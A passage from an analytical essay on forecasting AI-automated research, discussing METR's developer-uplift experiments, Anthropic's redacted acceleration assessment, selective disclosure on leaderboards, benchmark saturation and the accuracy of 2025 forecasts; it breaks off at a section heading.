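Real work also includes tasks that nobody could complete as described, perhaps because the request is unclear or the underlying idea is wrong. If more than a fifth of tasks at every length were like this, even a perfect agent would never reach 80% success, so it would have no 80% horizon. Benchmark builders try to remove such tasks, so part of Naam's gap may come from the tasks rather than the agents. Comparing agents with people on the same delegated tasks would show how large that part is. Naam's comparison also uses horizons that were inferred from benchmark scores, not measured directly. A factor of 33 is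 too large to dismiss, but it is not safe to take 20 months off a forecast because of it.

### Experiments with software developers

Controlled experiments measure how long people take to finish their own tasks, which avoids having to judge whether each piece of work is good enough. In METR's experiment of early 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* that the developers expected AI to save time, but the tasks took longer with it. The current estimate is that they took 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

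At that time, leading models could already pass the tests for 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. METR thinks the low acceptance rate among maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. A developer who has to repair half-acceptable code can easily lose the time AI saved in writing it. However, the experiment's result also reflects the developers' familiarity with their projects and the speed at which they already worked.

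METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers returning from the first experiment took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers even these modest gains unreliable because developers had started choosing tasks based on how useful they expected AI to be. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Some enthusiastic AI users did not want to take part at all, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

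Leaving a few such tasks out of an experiment can substantially lower the measured uplift. Suppose a developer has 100 hours of work and holds back 20 hours that AI would make ten times faster. If AI saves 10% of the time on the remaining 80 hours, the experiment would measure an uplift of 1.11x. All the work together would take 72 + 2 = 74 hours with AI, so the true uplift would be 1.35x.

Unfinished tasks probably add to this bias. Developers were less likely to complete tasks when they could not use AI, and one developer completed none of those tasks. If developers gave up on the slowest ones, the tasks they completed would make working without AI look faster than it was.

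This is selection bias in favour of later forecasts. The experiment and the benchmarks therefore can't simply be averaged, and the experiment's smaller effect doesn't prove that the benchmarks are wrong. METR believes AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more. Developers held back more tasks as AI improved, so the bias probably grew between the two experiments, and a trend drawn through both results would be too flat.

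### More code without as much more research

Experiments on single tasks also leave out other work people have to do before a company can release software, such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and fixing the problems that turn up.

Suppose coding is a third of the work behind each release. If AI makes coding three times as fast and everything else stays the same, Amdahl's law gives only about 29% more releases. A forecaster who counted lines of code would see a threefold increase.

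An anonymous commenter describes a possible case of this in OpenAI's charts (Grendel1209, 2026, *Grendel1209's Shortform*). Lines of code per contributor rose about eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled out. Experiments are closer to research progress than lines of code are, although they are still activity rather than results. Their number also depends on available computing power, so researchers might be using AI to run better experiments rather than more of them. Even so, a forecaster who estimated the speed of research from code output would get a much higher figure than one who used experiments.

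### How far the gaps could move a date

Most of these comparisons support a level gap. For code, the gap's effect on a forecast date can be estimated from METR's March 2026 study. The maintainers' scores lag the automatic ones by about 10 months if they rise as fast, at 28 points a year, and by about 16 months if they rise at the slower rate in METR's main result, about 18 points a year. Greenblatt's guess of a two- to threefold gap between METR's tasks and the work inside AI companies corresponds to a lag of 4 to 6 months, and Naam's much larger factor corresponds to about 20 months.

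Adding these delays together would overstate the total, because they partly reflect the same shortcomings. They also don't all apply to every forecast. A forecaster who has already allowed for messy work, as Lifland and Jurkovic did, would count the gap twice by adding another year. But a forecast that treats a benchmark score as the ability to do the job is probably at least several months too early.

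There is no comparable estimate for the slope. METR's code reviews are weak evidence that performance improves more slowly when reviewers judge the work, while the messier tasks suggest a similar rate of improvement. OpenAI's data support either conclusion, depending on the success rate. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving faster can't settle this, since it comes mostly from clearly defined tasks. The most reasonable starting assumption is that AI performance on real research improves about as fast as on the benchmarks, with a substantial chance that it improves more slowly, which would matter most for distant milestones.

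More data of the kind METR collected could narrow the range fairly quickly. The five models in its March study were released over about 15 months. If the same number of models were spread over 30 months, with reviews of the same quality, the standard error of the slope gap would fall by about half, from 5.5 points a year to under 3. A true gap of 9.6 points a year would then be clearly distinguishable from zero.

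## What AI companies publish and withhold

AI companies hold much of the best evidence about automated AI research, and forecasters see only what the companies choose to release. Good results attract customers, investors and recruits, so a company has reason to publish them and withhold bad ones. But a company may also withhold signs of progress, because details of how its models improve can help competitors, and evidence that AI is speeding up its own development can bring the company closer to thresholds in its safety policy. Selective disclosure can therefore bias a forecast in either direction, depending on the kind of evidence.

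### The best of 27 tries

The Chatbot Arena leaderboard ranks models by people's votes on which of two anonymous answers is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a handful of companies could privately test several variants of a model there and retract scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

If all 27 variants were equally good, luck would still inflate the best score, as it does with the agents' repeated training runs in InnovationEval. With independent, normally distributed errors, the best of the 27 scores would on average be about two standard errors above the true value. The best of five would be about 1.2 standard errors too high, and the best of a hundred about 2.5, so most of the inflation comes from the first few tries.

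If the variants differ in quality, the one with the top score also tends to be a better model. When true quality varies as much as chance error, the winner's score averages 2.8 standard errors above a typical variant's, and half of that lead is real. The other half is due to chance, and collecting new votes on the winner alone would remove it.

Companies with more data from the leaderboard can also train their models to do well on it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* conservatively estimates that even limited extra data can improve performance by up to 112% on a test set that resembles the leaderboard's questions. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the paper. They agreed to change how they choose which models voters see, but declined to publish scores for variants that companies never release.

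Publishing only the best of several private tries inflates a score, but this matters less for a long-run trend than for a ranking. If every company always published the best of 27 tries, each score would be too high by about the same amount and the slope of the trend would not change. If a company went from 5 private tries to 27, the change would add about 0.8 standard errors to its apparent improvement. That is small compared with several years of progress but could matter when comparing two successive models.

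### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at a company's internal evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees worked on it from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

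*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

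Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measurement came from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9x (95% confidence interval: 1.5x to 2.8x) |
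| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x |

The confidence interval understates the total uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to fit. The 1.1 to 2.9 range comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

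METR offered two explanations for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably overstates the acceleration. Anthropic's models may instead be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case 1.4 is probably too low.

The AI Futures Project estimated a 1.7x speed-up from AI by combining the 1.9x acceleration with METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of it. Using 1.4x instead gives about 1.3x. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and thought that factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to write, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

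### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help its competitors move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

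Readers can still partly check the overall figure, because METR's judgement of about 2 is close to the 1.9 from the published index. The hidden evidence may have made METR more confident in that number, but it does not seem to have changed it much. Readers cannot check the 80% figure this way. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted version.

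For a forecast, the 80% may matter more than the 1.9. If AI caused the acceleration, better AI should cause more of it, whereas the effect of a one-off improvement in training methods would not compound. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that such a one-off improvement may explain the acceleration. In the public index, OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when companies began using large-scale reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Each company seems to have sped up once, by a similar factor, and coding agents were not good enough in 2024 for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's speed-up.

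This is a serious alternative. It fits fairly well with METR's view that non-AI factors probably played a large role in late 2025, but it does less to explain METR's belief that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The redactions probably include the evidence that could decide between the two explanations.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, proposes another correction. When AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress depends on labour and research compute:

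$$\text{progress}\propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

If *C* grows in proportion to the boost that AI gives *L*, the labour term supplies 55% of the extra progress. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. The distinction between labour and compute matters for a forecast, even though AI arguably caused the extra compute spending too by creating more experiments to run, because a company can't keep increasing its research compute at the same rate if chips or money run short.

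### What unreleased models add

Leaving out unreleased models makes progress look slower. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9x. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule out the possibility that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos, a larger model than its predecessors, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz considers this a valid reading of the public data alone.

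A one-time jump and a lasting acceleration lead to very different dates. For example, if a milestone is 45 index points away and the old pace was 15 points a year, reaching it at that pace would take 36 months. A jump of 7.5 points would shorten this to 30 months, while doubling the pace would shorten it to 18.

The data could also show both a jump and a faster slope. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matches it quite well. nostalgebraist, by contrast, thinks the change of slope is visible in the public index too, though the data are sparse and noisy. The unreleased models make a faster slope more likely, but there are only a few of them, and some were barely ahead of public ones. In dprkay's analysis, two of them scored 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates,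 or about three weeks of progress at the current pace of 29 points a year.

Anthropic also decides which tests go into its index. For Claude Opus 4.8, it used 11 evaluations instead of the earlier 25. All the published scores shifted slightly, including those of older models, so *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* had to recalculate the relationship between the index and time horizons. There is no sign that Anthropic chose the 11 to make its models look better. But a different set of tests could change a trend, and outsiders can't recompute the trend without the individual scores.

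### Two versions of a risk report

Anthropic's risk reports give it a reason to understate acceleration, or at least to describe it cautiously. Its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when two things are true:

- Capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
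- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, not to growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic wrote in its public report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR saw, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

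The public wording was consistent with the private estimate, but also with much lower ones. If the remaining work would take 24 months at the old pace, it would take about 12 months at 1.97 times that pace and about 18 at 1.3 times. An outside forecaster who read "not yet by a factor of 2" could not tell which speedup was closer to the private estimate.

According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its public report that it was less confident in its conclusion because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

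METR had also criticised Anthropic's previous report, from February, for counting one missing survey response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own evaluations. In that report, Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. Both reports gave readers less reason to expect fast automation than a fuller account would have, although the miscounted response was a minor error.

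### Code counts and staff estimates

Anthropic is much more open about things that are easy to count. Tom's Hardware lists several figures that the company published days after it filed to go public in 2026. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2025. In a test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3 times and Mythos Preview about 52 times. Claude's success rate on the hardest and least-specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%.

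These figures are useful, but they mostly measure activity or work on clearly defined coding tasks. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The rise is still informative to forecasters. Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all the standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagree.

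In a simple version of the argument, research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If that share is one third, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^(1/3), or 2. If half the code is padding, the useful amount is only four times as large, and output is multiplied by 1.6. If there is no padding but coding's share is one half, output is multiplied by 2.8. The result therefore depends moderately on the quality of the code and more on coding's share of the work.

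Revenue has a different problem, which is that the combined growth rate can rise even when no company's growth rate does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it. If one company earns 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second.

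Staff estimates vary even more. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 a year later. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's early look at respondents' public output also suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

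Anthropic's staff survey, published with Mythos Preview, put the productivity gain from AI at 4x. Taken literally, this means AI helps as much as if everyone worked four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls that very unlikely and asks whether Anthropic as an institution believes it. By October, staff voting by emoji in informal Slack polls said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

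Cotra notes that a figure near 12x is compatible with capabilities improving only twice as fast. Suppose better algorithms supply 60% of progress and more training compute supplies 40%. Doubling total progress without faster growth in compute would then require algorithmic progress to rise to about 2.7 times its earlier rate, from 60% to 160% of the original total. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour would have to become about 7 times as productive. Cotra's calculation gives 4 to 9 times at the start, and perhaps 10 by now because the easy improvements are running out.

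The agreement with the polls does not confirm either number. If experiment compute grew in step with labour, as Tadepalli suggests, the required uplift in this example would be only 2.7. Still, the calculation is a good reason not to put a staff estimate of 12x into a forecast as if AI progress itself were 12 times faster.

### When silence is bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of a theory of what to infer when someone withholds evidence. Suppose a company knows a test result that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. It wants people to think the result is high, and it can prove the result or stay silent, but it can't lie. If people assume a silent company's result is the average, 50, every company with a higher result will publish. The companies still silent then average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues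 until only a company with the worst possible result has no reason to publish, so people should assume the worst about any silent company.

The argument holds only if a company loses nothing by publishing, but it does lose something if the result contains trade secrets. If that loss is equivalent to 20 points, companies with results below 40 stay silent. Their average result is 20, so silence still suggests a poor result, but not the worst possible one. The inference can fail completely if the loss grows with the result. If publishing gives away more than half of a result's value, even a company with a perfect 100 keeps less than the 50 that people would assume if it stayed silent, so no company publishes and people can't infer anything from silence.

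Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions resembles this last case. Competitors would most like to know about methods that greatly speed up research, so the missing evidence could support forecasts of early automation more strongly than the published evidence does. The redactions do not show that Anthropic was hiding weak results.

Readers can infer less from a company's silence when they don't know whether it has evidence to withhold. If there is an even chance that the company never ran the test, silence should lower their estimate only from 50 to about 41. Most readers didn't know that Meta had tested 27 variants, so they had no reason to distrust the score it chose to publish. Readers of METR's assessment do know that something is missing, because METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

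Finally, readers need to know in which direction, if either, the company wants to mislead them. A company preparing to sell shares may want its progress to look fast to investors, while one close to a safety threshold may want it to look slower. Anthropic was in both positions in 2026. Cotra notes that Anthropic wrote in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already had. A prospectus has to warn investors about risks, so Anthropic could have had more than one motive for including the statement.

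Anthropic sometimes publishes information that does not suit it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing alarming information it could have withheld, provided it did not silently leave out the worst. Its treatment of METR's reviews also varies by subject. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto or redact the reviewers' October work and redacted nothing. That review was fairly light and drew only on the internal risk report, whereas the November assessment contained details of how Anthropic improves its models. The difference in treatment is what one would expect if Anthropic mainly wanted to protect trade secrets.

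Anthropic controlled the supporting details but not the conclusion, so METR's overall verdict is better evidence than a figure that a company chose to announce. But METR's independence has limits. It depends on companies for access, and acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect whether it gets access again. In September, Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, which relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026). METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text, but readers can't see what changed in between.

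## Selection that makes progress look slower

Public evidence can also understate what AI can do. Companies keep their strongest models and some of their best evidence private, and the developers in METR's second experiment held back tasks that AI would have sped up a lot. The tests themselves can also understate AI's abilities. If the understatement is large enough, forecasts based on benchmarks may be too late.

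### Tasks that current models fail

A new benchmark is of little use if the leading models already score 95% on it, so builders often test candidate tasks on current models and drop the ones the models solve. BIG-Bench Hard, a language benchmark, contains the tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average person, taken from a larger collection.

Suppose a benchmark builder has 100 candidate tasks. A model always solves 40 of them, never solves another 40, and solves each of the last 20 half the time, so its true success rate is 50%. The builder runs the model once and keeps only the tasks it fails, which are the 40 it never solves and about 10 of the last 20. The model's score on the finished benchmark therefore starts at 0%. If someone ran the same model again, it would solve about 5 of these 50 tasks, so its score would rise by about 10 points even though the model had not improved.

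Keeping only the tasks that current models fail makes AI look less capable than it is, but it also makes early progress look faster. Forecasters may predict too late a date if they rely on the current score, or too early a date if they fit a trend to a benchmark's first few scores. Time horizons have the same weakness. If builders keep only the two-hour tasks that models fail, the models' measured horizons fall, even though those tasks still take people two hours.

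### When models reach the top of a test

A test also stops showing progress once models can do nearly everything in it. On the curve that Ho and colleagues use for their index, raising a score from 90% to 96% takes more than twice as large an improvement in capability as raising it from 50% to 60%. If 4% of the tasks are broken, no model can score above 96%. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can only rank models. If so, a small rise in a score might reflect a large gain in capability or almost none, which is a problem for claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down.

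Hours are a more natural scale, but measuring a time horizon requires tasks that are long enough. In early 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The task set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, extending much further above the estimate than below it, so the true horizon could easily have been much longer. At a four-month doubling time, going from 12 to 60 hours takes about nine months.

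In November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's capability update, which raised this ceiling. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

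The earlier doubling time was about four months, so the trend measured with the longer tasks was not very different. Going from a work week to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings, which would take about 20 months at the new rate and 23 at the old one. In this case the ceiling mostly made it hard to tell how good the newest models were.

Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The old task set had too few long tasks and too few that required judgement, so the update corrected for selection in both directions. However, a result of zero doesn't distinguish a model that is nearly good enough from one that is hopeless. Models could get better at designing evaluations for some time before the results showed it, as happened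 with the experiment that models failed to reproduce until GPT-5.

METR's method for timing people may also make AI look worse. METR bases a task's length only on the people who completed it, but if half the people who tried a task failed, it is probably harder than the successful times suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with the failed attempts included, and the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%, or roughly one and a half to two months of progress. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons more, up or down by a factor of 2.3.

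The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had worked on the harder tasks. If they had, the times recorded for long tasks would be shorter than an ordinary professional would need, and horizons would be growing faster than METR estimates.

### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and asked whether each could still separate the leading models. They took the gap Δ between the best score and the fifth best, and compared it with the uncertainty in that gap, SE:

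$$S=\exp\!\big(-(\Delta/\text{SE})^2\big)$$

The index *S* is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues class values of at least 0.7 as high or very high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

That number depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate uncertainty. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, they treat each test as if it had the square root of its number of questions. Suppose a test has 500 questions, the best model scores 81% and the fifth best scores 77%. The index is then about 0.90, but it would be 0.09, which is low saturation, if all 500 questions were counted. When they counted every question, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks hardly changed. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than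 of how many are saturated.

The index can also be just as high when models are far from solving a test, for example if the best five all score about 20%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is often hard to tell from saturation. Forecasters should treat the two differently, because saturation hides progress, while stagnation may mean there hasn't been any.

Benchmark builders can't easily avoid saturation. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with fixed answers. Benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as those with public ones, though the sample had only four private benchmarks. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of the formula used to measure saturation.

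### Small budgets and weak tools

A model's score depends on the prompt, the tools and the computing budget it gets, and AI companies can usually provide better ones than outside evaluators can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. His figure is a loose remark rather than a measurement, and it doesn't distinguish between using more computing power on each task and running more tasks.

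More computing power helps most when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. If good tests exist, a program can use them to find the correct solution. Otherwise an expert has to read all ten answers, and may choose the wrong one. Evaluations that use little computing power therefore understate AI's ability mainly on tasks that are easy to check. Giving models more computing power would raise their benchmark scores, but it could also widen the gap between those scores and their performance on the rest of research.

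Progress would look too slow if companies' budgets and tools improved faster than evaluators' did, which is plausible given how much long tests now cost. If evaluators fell short of the models' best performance by the same amount every year, the trend would stay the same.

### What happens to solved tests

Once models have solved a benchmark, people stop running it and move to a harder one. Suppose models score 95% on five benchmarks and 15% on another five. A year later, models have gone from 15% to 95% on the second five, and researchers have replaced the first five with new benchmarks on which models score 15%. The average score is 55% in both years, despite a great deal of progress. Someone who looks only at current benchmarks will always find many things that AI can't do.

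Benchmark retirement may also affect Akhtar and colleagues' study of saturation, which included only benchmarks with reasonably up-to-date results. The study could therefore have missed tests that everyone abandoned after models solved them. This might help explain why age made so little difference. Saturation was high for 43% of benchmarks released in the past two years and 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant.

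Indices such as the ECI reduce this problem by keeping the old scores and linking them to the new ones. But they can't recover progress that no one measured, such as improvements on an old test after scores reached its ceiling.

All four mechanisms affect tasks that somebody can already test, so correcting for them would not reveal anything about research that nobody tests. They can still offset some of the bias from testing mostly checkable work. In the earlier example, AI succeeded at 80% of the easily checked tasks but only 50% of all tasks. If builders had dropped enough easy tasks to lower the benchmark score to 60%, the score would overstate AI's success rate on all tasks by 10 points instead of 30. But the two errors have different causes, so a forecaster can't assume that they will cancel out or keep the same relative size as models improve.

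### The forecasts for 2025

The best available test of whether forecasters generally expected too much progress on benchmarks is a survey by the AI Digest, in which 421 people predicted results for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project reviewed the answers together. Half the respondents expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the group had early timelines.

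| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain as a share of the predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
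| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The RE-Bench result may understate progress because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher.

Some respondents did not extrapolate the existing trend on Cybench. Many also allowed for selective disclosure. They thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because a model's hacking ability might bring the company more scrutiny, but the high scores were published anyway.

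The overshoot on SWE-bench Verified is harder to explain. Respondents argued that its tasks suited reasoning models, that companies were optimising for it, and that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores start to climb. Epoch AI considers all three arguments broadly correct. Flawed questions probably did not hold scores down to 81%, since other analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%, and models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. The remaining problems may have been difficult for the models, or the difference could be due to chance.

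The miss was also larger than it appears in the table. OpenAI's o3 had already raised the best score to 71.7% around the time of the survey. From that score, models made only 56% of the predicted gain. Even so, one forecast out of five being too high is little evidence that forecasters overestimate progress on benchmarks, especially as companies had trained their models so heavily on this kind of task.

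### Outcomes outside benchmarks

The same survey asked about revenue, risk and public opinion. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, and Epoch AI calculates that about $6.4 billion would have been better. Even from that higher figure, the doubling or tripling that many respondents expected would have given at most $19.2 billion.

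Respondents also put the chances that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. If the three decisions were independent, the respondents' estimates implied only a 12% chance of that, so the forecasts may have been too low. By contrast, they expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and the actual figure was about 0.6%.

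These results don't depend on a benchmark score alone, but they are far from measuring automated AI research. Revenue can grow because a company finds more customers for its coding tools, even if the tools can't choose a good experiment. The risk ratings are closer to measuring capability, but OpenAI decides when to change them.

Forecasts of how much AI speeds up research are more directly relevant. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration at Anthropic, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Compared with METR's later estimate, both forecasts seem too low, as does the AI Futures Project's. But that estimate relies largely on clearly defined tasks, so it is only a partial test of the forecasts.

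Naam compares a forecast with data on real work and reaches the opposite conclusion. At 80% success, the horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 114 times as long as those inside Google. For OpenAI, most of the difference comes from the 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real work, and the scenario's horizons are only about three times as long as the benchmark horizons. The 80% horizons are uncertain, but the comparison suggests that a forecaster can predict benchmarks fairly well and still be far off about real work.

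### Forecasts that needed quick revision

On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. METR then published its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, and by March 5 Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. Models still had ten months to reach 24 hours. From 12 hours in February, the horizon would reach about 32 hours by December even at the old doubling time of seven months, and 68 hours at a doubling time of four months.

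Cotra's new guess in March was more than 100 hours, provided that it could still be measured. METR's November update put the leading models at about a work week, or roughly 40 hours, which is well above the January median but well below the March guess. METR had changed its task set in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but Cotra seems to have overcorrected.

Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) described a case where progress fell short of a fast scenario. Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments for very rapid progress in 2025, which could have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. Horizons did grow faster than in 2024, doubling about every 135 days instead of every 185, but there was no very large jump.

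Essays like these are a weaker record than the survey because their authors choose when to look back and which predictions to discuss, whereas the survey fixed its questions in advance and reported every answer. Together, though, the essays and the survey count against the idea that forecasters routinely overestimate progress on benchmarks.

### Two separate errors

A good record on benchmarks does not show that benchmarks represent research. Let *F* be a forecast of a benchmark score, *B* the actual score, and *R* the success rate of the same models on real research. If someone uses the forecast to predict performance on real research, the error is

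$$F-R=(F-B)+(B-R)$$

Suppose forecasters predict that models will score 60% on a benchmark, the models score 73%, and the same models succeed at 40% of real research tasks. The forecast was 13 points too low for the benchmark but 20 points too high for research. The survey measures only the gap between the forecast and the benchmark score, *F* − *B*. Selection bias is in the gap between the benchmark score and research success, which would not shrink even if forecasters predicted every benchmark perfectly.

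The survey results weakly suggest that people disagree mainly about this second part. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected such machines later. They tended to predict faster progress, but a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think human-level machines are far off. Epoch AI names this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a researcher who has argued that full automation is decades away. More years of benchmark forecasts would therefore do little to settle their disagreement.

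### Who becomes a forecaster

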